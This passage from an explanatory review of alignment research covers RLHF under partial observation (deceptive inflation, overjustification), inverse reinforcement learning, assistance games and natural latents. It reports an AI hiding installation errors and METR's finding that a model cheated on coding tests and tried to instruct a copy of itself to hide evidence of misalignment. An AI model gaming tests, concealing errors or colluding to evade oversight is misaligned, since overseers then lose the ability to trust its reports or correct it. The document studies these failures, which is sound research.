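The person is more likely to prefer the sequence with the higher G_obs. Standard RLHF assumes that people see everything, so it treats G_obs as if it were G. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value, J, is the average of G under that policy, and the estimate of its value, J_obs, is the average of G_obs. Lang and his co-authors prove that, when the events fully determine the observations, RLHF with unlimited data favours the policies that maximize J_obs.

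Their main theorem says how such a policy goes wrong. Some sequences look better than they are and others look worse. Call the average amount of overestimation under a policy E+ and the average amount of underestimation E−. Then for any policy,

J_obs − J = E+ − E−

Suppose one policy maximizes J_obs but not J, and another maximizes J but not J_obs. The first has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E+ − E− must be larger, which requires a higher E+, a lower E−, or both. The paper calls a rise in both E+ and J_obs deceptive inflation, and a fall in both E− and J overjustification. The theorem is that the first policy must show at least one of these relative to the second.

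In the river example, suppression raises E+ from 0.005 under repair to 0.195, which is deceptive inflation. It also lowers E− slightly, from 0.023 to 0.020, and lowers J, so it meets the definition of overjustification as well. The definitions are broader than their names suggest, since suppressing a newspaper does not justify anything.

Two small cases illustrate the names. In the first, an AI assistant installs a graphics driver and then a second package, and the person sees only a log. The assistant can attempt the second installation normally, attempt it with error messages switched off, or skip it. If the log does not mention the second package, the person can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or failed to install it and hid the error. If the person thinks a hidden error is unlikely enough, the assistant learns to hide errors. Suspicion can help here, unlike in the river example,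 because a suspicious person may rate a log that omits the second package below one that shows an error.

In the second case, a successful installation produces no message by default. The assistant can turn on detailed logging, but the person dislikes reading long logs. If the person too readily assumes that no message means the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce the long log anyway. This is overjustification. Lang and his co-authors compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss next steps.

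Simple agents were trained on the judgements of a simulated person, whose level of suspicion was varied. In the first case, the agents' behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted. In the second, it did so in all but four settings. These results confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about how large language models behave.

Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning algorithm what the person would believe after each observation. This produced the best policy in three of four tests where standard RLHF had not, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the first installation case, even unlimited feedback leaves the person's values ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages were on or off, so the algorithm can learn only an average value for the two from the person's choices, and could conclude that the person loves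 having error messages off.

The gap between J_obs and J disappears if the person knows the AI's policy exactly and reasons ideally about an environment they understand. Lang et al. call these conditions unrealistic. The conditions are close to what Wentworth requires for ranking actions, and they would also protect the resident by the river.

### Cheating on a measurement

Some of the behaviour in these models has appeared in trained systems. Lang et al. mention an experiment reported in 2017 in which evaluators misinterpreted the movements of a simulated robot hand. They also cite 2024 papers by Wen et al. and Denison et al. as evidence that training on feedback from people with a partial view or limited time can produce deceptive behaviour. These cases fit the theory closely because a person's mistaken judgement was part of the training, but the systems were much weaker than today's.

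In a more recent case, METR, an organization that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR 2026). METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the model attempted more than a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

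METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The evaluation's result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

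| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, led METR to believe that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the highest figure probably reflects the cheating more than the model's skill.

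METR's evaluation is good evidence that a capable model will sometimes raise a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The observable is whether the model passes the tests, and the latent variable is whether it can do the work. The case fits the delusion box better than the SmartVault, because the model did not need to represent anybody's beliefs to raise the score. The evaluation does not test Lang's theorem, because it does not show what in the model's training caused the cheating. METR notes that prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often models cheat.

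METR also reports that the model concealed misbehaviour. In incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. This fits the distinction better, because hiding evidence has little purpose except to affect what somebody believes. But METR describes these incidents only briefly, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

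METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR would worry more if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection. The resident by the river has the same difficulty interpreting a year of clean headlines, because both the repair and the suppression make them more likely. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release cannot settle whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

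## Inferring values when person and AI model the world differently

An AI could infer what people want from their behaviour instead of collecting their judgements of its work. Behaviour is useful evidence because people usually act with some care when they have to live with the results. But what someone does depends on what they believe as well as what they want, and the standard methods make little allowance for beliefs that differ from the AI's own.

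### From behaviour to reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the task in 2000. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes their definition, in which the learner has measurements of an actor's behaviour and must "determine the reward function being optimized".

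The learner describes the person's situation with five things:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
- A, the set of actions the person can take
- T(s, a, s′), the transition rule, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- γ, a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

The learner knows all of these except R. It observes states and actions, then tests candidate reward functions. For each candidate, it uses T to compute Q(s, a), the total reward the person could expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The learner keeps a candidate if the person always took an action with the highest Q. Many candidates pass this test, including one that gives zero reward to everything, because then no action is better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore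 preferred a reward function under which the observed behaviour earns much more reward than the alternatives.

People also make mistakes, and later versions allow for this by assuming noisy rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / [the sum of exp(βQ(s, a′)) over all actions a′]

Better actions are more likely, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate R after a series of observations:

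P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × P(a0 | s0) × P(a1 | s1) × ...

This calculation assumes in three places that the person and the learner share a model. R is a function of states that the learner's designer listed. Q depends on T, and the learner uses its own T as though the person expected the same consequences. Each s in the record is the state the learner perceived, but the formula treats it as the state the person was responding to.

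### The cursed field

Suppose a villager fetches water every day. The path across a field takes 5 minutes, and the road around it takes 15. The villager believes the field is cursed and that crossing it may make their children ill, so they take the road on 95% of days and absent-mindedly take the path on the rest.

The learner's model has a path, a road and a field, but no curse. It assumes that each minute of walking costs 1 unit of reward and that being in the field costs an unknown amount w. If β is 1, then

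P(road) = 1 / (1 + exp(10 − w))

Setting this to 0.95 gives w = 10 + ln 19, or about 12.9. The learner infers that the villager dislikes being in the field about as much as 13 minutes of walking. A learner with no variable for the field does worse because it can only adjust how much the villager dislikes each minute of walking. Its best fit is −0.29, which would mean that the villager enjoys walking.

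The figure of 12.9 predicts the villager's route well until something changes. Suppose a priest lifts the curse after 100 trips, and the villager crosses the field on all of the next 100. Nothing in the learner's model has changed, so it pools the data from all 200 trips. The villager took the road on 95 of them, which gives a w of 9.9 and predicts a roughly even chance of taking the road each day, although the villager took it on 95 of the first 100 trips and none of the next 100.

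An AI that acted on the wrong reward could also help in the wrong way. It might pave over the field, which would remove the field from its model, but the villager would still believe the ground was cursed. The AI would have no reason to get the children vaccinated, even though the villager walked the extra ten minutes to protect their health. Watching more detours would only make the AI more confident in the wrong reward.

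### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors' 2016 paper pointed out other faults in inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that learns from its owner's mornings that coffee is rewarding should not want coffee for itself. The owner is also a poor teacher if they make coffee as efficiently as possible while the robot looks on. The paper proposed a game in which the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Such games are now known as assistance games. Formally, a game is

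M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P0, γ⟩

S and γ are as before. A^H and A^R are the actions available to the human and the robot, and T now depends on the actions of both. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward if the true parameter is θ. Both players know P0, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. At the start, the human learns θ and the robot does not. At each step, both observe the current state, choose their actions, see each other's choice and receive the same reward.

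Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the value of teaching with a person who wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to this person and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items as a demonstration, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Someone acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would infer only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, the mean of the remaining values, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person and the robot both understand that one of each signals a weak preference, the person can make one of each. The demonstration is then worth 0.04 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

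This works because the robot lacks only one number. Both players already agree on what paperclips and staples are and how many of each there are. This also makes the games easier to solve than most games with private information. The paper proves that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

### When each side sees only part of the state

In practice, neither the person nor the AI sees everything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) adds a set of possible observations for each player, Ω^H and Ω^A, and a rule O that gives the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions.

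Even an assistant that shares the person's goals may then have reason to give them less information. It may do so to signal something only it has seen, to learn the person's preferences from their choices, or to make the decision easier for someone prone to error. This leaves the person less certain about the state, but if they know the game and the assistant's policy, they can still form calibrated beliefs about it, meaning that things they consider 80% likely happen 80% of the time.

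They can do this because the game still has one set of states, one transition rule and one prior. In the field example, suppose a bull sometimes grazes there and the villager, unlike the learner, can see it from the gate. The learner has a variable for the bull and gives it a 5% chance of being there. It also knows that the villager takes the road on 95% of days with a bull and almost never otherwise. After seeing one detour, the learner should be more than 99% sure that there is a bull, so it can explain the detour correctly and has also learned something about the field.

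In the curse example, the learner has no variable whose probability the detour could raise. Better cameras or longer observation would not help. R is a function of s, so if the villager cares about something that s leaves out, no value of θ gives the right reward function.

If S were the complete physical state of the world, somebody would have to supply a function that picks the children out of a list of particles, which is also the drawback of reductive utility, and S would still not include the curse.

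Recent work has mostly addressed a different problem, the amount of computation that assistance games require. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handled about 10^400 possible reward parameters in its environment, while most earlier experiments had around ten or fewer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the game exactly when the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single time step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant who learn to cooperate over repeated interactions. In the long run, these methods guarantee about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best joint policy, and the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless two classes of computational problem are the same. These advances do not correct a wrong list of states, so an assistant that has one will still pave over the field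 even if it computes perfectly.

### Inferring the person's beliefs about consequences

A learner could instead model the villager as having their own transition rule, in which crossing the field sometimes leads to sick children. The reward can then depend on the children's health, which is a variable in both the learner's model and the villager's. But this brings back the ambiguity between beliefs and desires from Jeffrey's theory. An expected harm of 12.9 could be a 10% chance of a harm of 129 or a 50% chance of a harm of 25.8.

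Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, avoided this problem by starting with tasks whose rewards they already knew. When a person's goal is known, their odd steering is evidence of how they think the controls work, which the learner can then use to infer their aims in new tasks. The learner needs several training tasks with different goals. With only one, it could fit any behaviour with a model in which the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal.

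In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of users who misunderstood how their actions worked, while the new method, which learns users' beliefs first, succeeded. Inferring beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the new method. Reddy and colleagues also tested 12 people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players flew as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The software inferred where each player expected an action to take the craft, then chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players crashed significantly less often and landed successfully more often. Their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

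This is good evidence that mistaken beliefs explain some human errors better than random noise does. But the people and the software used the same state variables, such as the craft's position, speed and angle, and differed only in their models of how one state leads to the next. In the continuous tasks, at most seven numbers described a player's beliefs. The method also needs tasks with known rewards, which are easy to find in a game but much harder to find for someone's deepest concerns.

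Even researchers who model people's beliefs tend to assume, for convenience, that people know the facts. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives an equation for inferring a person's goals and beliefs together, then simplifies it by assuming that the person knows the environment perfectly.

### Simplified models and concept alignment

People may also leave things they could have noticed out of their models. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) propose that a person facing a task first forms a construal, a simplified version of the task, and then plans within it. A construal saves effort but can lead to worse choices.

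Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, put construals into inverse reinforcement learning. Their example is Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers it. They have the learner infer the reward R and the construed transition rule T̃ together:

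P(R, T̃ | observations) ∝ P(observations | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

They tested this with mazes containing a pink goal, a yellow goal and blocks with pale notches that a person could walk through. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred the pink goal but did not understand notches, so it could reach that goal in only one maze out of three. The standard learner inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The joint learner correctly inferred pink, as did 70 of 100 human participants. In the other three cases, at least 98% of participants were right.

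The participants' average answers about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and 0.76 with the standard learner's, though these figures come from only four cases. The instructions also helped participants by telling them that everyone goes to their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, and that some people overlook notches. An observer who has to discover both facts has a much harder task.

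Rane and colleagues also quote a bound on how much the standard learner can lose by assuming the wrong transition rule:

loss ≤ [γ / (1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest difference between T and T̃)

If the difference is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the bound is 9 times the largest reward. If γ is 0.99, the bound is 990 times the largest reward, but it is uninformative because two policies can't differ by more than 200 times the largest reward at that γ. The bound shows that small misunderstandings could greatly reduce reward over long periods, and the mazes are better evidence that they sometimes do.

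Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue more generally that AI systems and people must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. The maze experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. The learner could not get the values right while it had the concepts wrong, but it inferred both at the same time, so neither had to come first.

Construals may also change in the middle of a task. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people simulate what will happen, use the simulation to decide where to look, and add an object to their model only when it seems to matter. The paper's computer model makes useful predictions while representing only a small share of the objects in a scene. If people work this way, a learner can't infer someone's construal once and rely on it,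 because the person may notice the unlocked door halfway down the street.

All these construals leave out parts of a world that the observer already models. Alice's model, for example, is the observer's model with some doors missing. The villager's model includes a curse that the observer's model lacks, so simplifying the observer's model can't produce it.

### Modelling what an evaluator believes

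Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the person separate variables of their own. Their work is about ratings rather than behaviour, but the problem is the same. They assume that a person judges events by a list of features and gives each feature ω a weight R(ω). Let λ(ξ, ω) be how much of feature ω a course of events ξ really contains, and ε(o, ω) how much of it the person believes is there after seeing o. Then

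true value of ξ = the sum over all ω of λ(ξ, ω) × R(ω)

rating of o = the sum over all ω of ε(o, ω) × R(ω)

A learner that knows ε can infer the weights from the ratings, and one that also knows λ can work out the true values. In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
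| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Four equations determine the four weights, which are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Four ratings are enough here because the learner already knows which features matter to Alice and how she perceives each story.

In another example, a reviewer rates pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that the reviewer misses. The learner can't tell from these ratings how the reviewer feels about security flaws, and a reward function that favours flaws fits the data perfectly. Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the reviewer does notice solves the problem, even though they still misjudge the other piece. More generally, the learner can recover the true values if every possible combination of features is a weighted sum of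 combinations that the person believes they have seen.

This framework can represent the curse. The villager's ε includes a feature "cursed", and the learner would infer its weight from the villager's ratings. But the learner also needs λ, which specifies how much curse a walk across the field really contains. If the designer enters zero, the weight has no effect on the true value, and the AI will cross the field. Crossing might be right, but the designer decided it by choosing λ, and nothing the villager did or said supports it.

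Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has an explicit list of a person's features. They show that a learner can still infer the person's values with a different list if it can express every pattern of values and ratings that the true list can, and if the ratings leave nothing undetermined. They suggest that large pretrained models might supply such a list. The proposal is preliminary, and their paper is theoretical, with no experiment to support it.

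### What behaviour leaves open

Even a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete record of someone's behaviour would face some ambiguities. Some are harmless, such as the choice of unit for measuring reward.

It is harder to infer how the valuer feels about the stranger in Mumbai, because choices between lunches look the same whether the valuer wishes the stranger well or ill. An AI could try to create informative choices, for example by offering the valuer a way to donate to a clinic in Mumbai, but it can't offer a real choice about the past. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) shows that a learner can learn the reward function efficiently when its own policies strongly affect what the person's actions lead to. de Font-Reaulx proposes inferring values from other values. For example, someone who gives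 to a local clinic because they hate to see children suffer probably also cares about children in Mumbai. This is sensible, but it assumes that people's values have a rational structure, and some people care only about their own town.

Behaviour can't even show whether someone's values take hidden variables as inputs. For any utility function u over latent variables X, we can define another over only the person's observations o and actions a:

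u′(o, a) = the person's expected value of u(X), given o and a

An ideal reasoner with u′ makes the same choices as one with u. In the example of the smiling friend, u′ gives 0.86 to an unprompted smile, 0.4 to its absence, and 0.7 to any image that follows an order to smile. Someone who cared only about images and orders, and scored them this way, would act like someone who cared about the friend.

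This u′ looks contrived, so one might hope that a preference for simple explanations would rule out such alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that simplicity isn't enough in a closely related case. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour p(R). Without assumptions about p, any reward function fits any behaviour, including these:

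| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the villager |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always does what the villager does | 0 for everything | They want nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the villager does, 0 for anything else | They want to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the villager does, 0 for anything else | They hate everything they do and always choose the worst |

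One can measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits the villager's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each explanation in the table adds only a few lines to that description, so all of them are close to the minimum length. The true explanation also has an opposite, in which the villager wants their children to fall ill but chooses the actions that serve that goal worst. Turning the true explanation into its opposite takes little more than adding two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell which one is true.

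Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that they have to assume a "reasonable" programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. They also only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than those in the table. This is plausible, since the true explanation would have to specify every human bias in detail. The argument about opposites does not need this conjecture and is harder to avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the learner knows the villager's behaviour completely and uses the right set of states, so a learner with the wrong states would be in an even worse position.

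### How people read each other's aims

One objection is that people infer each other's aims all the time and often agree about them. Nobody who watches the villager take the long way round thinks the villager is trying and failing to harm their children. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. Their result shows only that a learner cannot infer values from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone, and they hope that a few modest assumptions would let it infer the rest from data.

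The models of human judgement described earlier suggest what some of those assumptions are. The model in the food-truck study had to assume that walking takes effort, that people can't see through buildings, and that they mostly do what they think will get them what they want. A learner that had to recognize the villager's reasons would also need to assume that people fear invisible harms, pass those fears on to each other, and commonly care about their children. Asking the villager would help a great deal, but speech is behaviour too, and the perverse villager in the table could say the same words, so the learner would still have to assume that people usually mean what they say.

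These assumptions are not entirely universal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People can also use their own minds as a rough guide to other people's, an advantage that an AI may lack. A neighbour who has never heard about the field still knows what a curse is, and can guess from a detour and a worried look that the villager believes the field is cursed.

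An AI can do the same without believing in curses. It needs a variable for what the villager believes about the field, in addition to its own variables for the field itself. Human writing describes many haunted houses and forbidden groves, so a model trained on it may well have learned something that could serve as this variable. To use it, the designers would still have to find it among the model's other variables and check that it matches what the villager means by a curse.

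## Translating a variable from one world model to another

An AI may well have a variable that corresponds to the villager's belief in the curse, or to a friend's happiness, but its designers cannot find it just by checking the AI's predictions. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have very different internal structures, as in the example of the loaded die. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace this difficulty to a 1975 paper by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

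People nevertheless translate between their models whenever they talk. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be very hard unless they had already narrowed down what the words might mean. This is good evidence that people's variables largely match each other's, but weaker evidence that an AI's variables would match theirs, because a baby and its parents have the same kind of brain.

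### Matching the states of two models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) presents an early procedure for translating a utility function. Its motivating example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has an obvious way to evaluate outcomes.

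The procedure applies to simpler models with a finite list of hidden states. For each action, a model has a table T of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It also has a table A, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's actions and observations stay the same when it changes models. The agent needs a map F that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

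To find F, de Blanc looks for the closest thing to a perfect match between the models. He adds a second map G, from old states to new ones, and measures how well each model can replace the other. For example, the agent can predict the effect of an action by translating its new state with F, looking up the effect in the old model, and translating the result back with G. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the two models should also predict similar observations. He measures each discrepancy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q), which is zero when the probabilities Q equal P and grows as Q gives less weight to things that P makes likely. The agent looks for the F and G that minimize

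the sum over all actions of [D(T_new ‖ G T_old F) + D(T_old ‖ F T_new G)] + D(A_new ‖ A_old F) + D(A_old ‖ A_new G)

Each product reads from right to left, so G T_old F means translate, act, translate back.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best F that his program found matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and new squares 2 and 4 with old squares 2 and 3. It splits the new middle square almost equally between old squares 2 and 3 (0.503 and 0.496). The right end of the new corridor therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which seems correct.

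The answer is harder to defend if the agent cares about the middle. Suppose old square 2 was worth 10, because the agent's savings were buried there, and old square 3 was worth 4. The new middle square would then be worth

(0.503 × 10) + (0.496 × 4) ≈ 7.0

But the 0.503 reflects only how similarly the squares behave when the agent walks around. It is not the probability that the savings are under the new square, or of anything else the agent could find out by digging.

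The measure of fit is also arbitrary. It counts every state equally, however rarely the agent visits it, and no principle determines how to weigh mismatched observations against mismatched movements. De Blanc calls the method "ad-hoc" and says it would need too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, his program found several solutions that it could not improve by small steps, and he reported the best of ten runs. The measure also cannot distinguish states that play the same role, because it uses only the structure of the models. A child's blanket and its perfect copy feel the same and respond the same way to everything the child does, so a map that swaps them fits as well as one that doesn't.

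### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell do not compare maps between two known models. They look for variables that a valuer could translate into any model of a broad class, without knowing which one the AI has. In their set-up, X1 and X2 are two observables, such as two parts of a scene. L is a latent variable in the valuer's model, and L′ is a latent variable in the AI's. There are three conditions:

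- Agreement on observables: both models give the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2.
- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent once the latent is known, so P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L). The same goes for L′ in the AI's model.
- Redundancy: each observable is enough to work out L, so L = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Their first theorem is that any variable that mediates between the observables determines any variable that the observables encode redundantly. Their second is that, given agreement and mediation, the valuer can be certain that L is a function of L′, whatever L′ the AI uses, if and only if L is natural.

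The intuition behind the first theorem is that all the information X1 and X2 share has to pass through the mediator, L′. If each alone determines L, the mediator must contain L. In the exact case, X1 and X2 are independent given any value of L′, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. But f1(X1) and f2(X2) are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So each value of L′ leaves just one possible value of L. The proof uses the agreement condition to ensure that f1(X1) and f2(X2) are equal in the AI's model as well as the valuer's.

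This proves the "if" half of the second theorem. The "only if" half uses the fact that X1 is itself a mediator, since X2 adds no information about X1 once X1 is known. An AI could therefore use X1 as its L′ or, by symmetry, X2. For a guarantee that covers both of these AIs, a valuer needs an L that is a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which is the redundancy condition.

Suppose a factory makes gloves in one size, and each pair is either red or blue. X1 is the appearance of the left glove and X2 that of the right. Each glove also has its own random scuffs, so the colour is a natural latent. One AI might instead keep track of the dye batch, where batches 1 to 3 are red and 4 to 6 are blue, and could work out the colour from the batch. Another might posit no hidden variable and treat the right glove as resembling the left, in which case it could infer the colour from the left glove.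 Similarly, the agent that modelled the loaded die without a bias can estimate the bias from its record of the rolls.

But suppose the valuer treasures batch 2 because their grandmother mixed the dye. Neither glove reveals its batch, so an AI that tracks only colour may have nothing to translate the batch into. People often value originals for a history that the object doesn't reveal. Such a history can still be a natural latent if other things record it, such as a receipt and a photograph, but not if the object is the only evidence.

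### Coins, gases and a friend's happiness

Real evidence is rarely as clear as the colour of a glove, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions of the theorems. They measure error by entropy, the average amount of uncertainty, where a fair coin toss has one bit. If the redundancy error is the uncertainty about L that remains after seeing one observable, then

uncertainty about L, given L′ ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

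In the worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between the two batches with no error. The two medians usually match, but they can differ if the coin is nearly fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so this affects only about 6% of the possible coins, for which the second median is uncertain by about one bit. The exact calculation gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the errors separately for each batch reduces this bound to 0.058 bits.

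The median isn't a natural latent, because coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both produce mostly heads, so knowing the median alone would not make the batches independent. The temperature of a gas is closer to being one. In a sealed container at equilibrium, any moderately sized chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in widely separated chunks are nearly independent, because the chaotic movement of the molecules destroys any other connection between them. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as an intuitive example and do not calculate the errors. If it is right, de Blanc's agent could still find the temperature in any later theory that makes the same predictions about separate chunks of gas and explains what they have in common.

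The same calculation applies to the valuer who was 70% sure that a friend was happy, and so had 0.88 bits of uncertainty. Suppose X1 and X2 are whether the friend smiles at each of two meetings, with the same probabilities as before (80% if happy, 30% if not). After one meeting, an average of 0.72 bits remains, so the bound is 1.43 bits, which is useless because it exceeds the valuer's initial uncertainty. If X1 instead covers 20 meetings in one month and X2 covers 20 in the next, and the friend's happiness does not change, the redundancy error falls to about 0.03 bits and the bound to less than 0.06. Happiness can therefore be approximately natural over large bodies of evidence even though no single smile establishes it. Wentworth and Lorell group a thousand rolls of a die into two batches of 500 for a similar reason.

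### What the guarantee leaves out

The villager expects children who cross the field to fall ill more often, and the AI does not. Because they disagree about this observable, the theorem does not cover those illnesses. It applies as long as the two models agree about X1 and X2, even if they differ about everything else. But people want an AI's help partly because it predicts things better than they do, so this condition is likely to fail in some of the cases where they need help most.

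The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe into X1 and X2. This is easy for gloves but harder for a friendship, or when an AI learned about forests from text and a person learned about them by walking in them. Wentworth and Lorell assume this agreement rather than derive it.

Two observables have an exact natural latent only when some quantity takes the same value in both and the two are independent once that quantity is known. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases are usually approximate, and even those can require compromise. For example, a coin's bias has endless decimal places, and no batch of flips reveals them all. Rounding the bias makes it easier to estimate from each batch but leaves some of the dependence between the batches unexplained.

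Even a perfect natural latent only guarantees that a translation exists. The function from L′ to L could be very hard to compute, and the theorem does not show how to find it. The direct translator in the SmartVault example was such a function, but training might produce the human simulator instead. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to do "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents". An AI that has learned human language may already have done much of that work, but its designers would not know from this alone where in the AI to look.

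A further problem arises when the AI acts. The theorem concerns a single probability distribution, so two variables that always go together count as the same variable. Suppose that in all the valuer's evidence, happy friends have a cheerful manner and unhappy ones do not. Happiness and manner are then functions of each other, and an AI that has only a variable for manner satisfies the theorem. If the AI coaches an unhappy friend to act cheerful, the friend's manner changes but their happiness does not, and the AI's variable tracks manner instead of the happiness the valuer cares about. The valuer who considered ordering a friend to smile needed a causal model for the same reason.

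It is also unclear how much of what people value the theory covers. In June 2026, a researcher reading the literature complained that its examples are mostly volumes of gas, biased coins, dogs and trees, and very rarely friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. One reply noted that rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats look quite different, and what they share seems to be that one person can sit on them, so a mind with no interest in sitting might not group them together. This is a reasonable worry, but an object's use can leave traces, such as worn seats, tables of a matching height and people sitting down, and an observer could notice what these have in common. Honesty may be a harder case. Another reply argued that approval is part of what the word means, since an ambush in wartime is deceptive but few people would call it dishonest. If so, someone would have to share, or at least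 model, the speaker's approval to apply the word correctly.

The lack of harder examples may partly reflect how few people work on the subject. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers.

### Condensation

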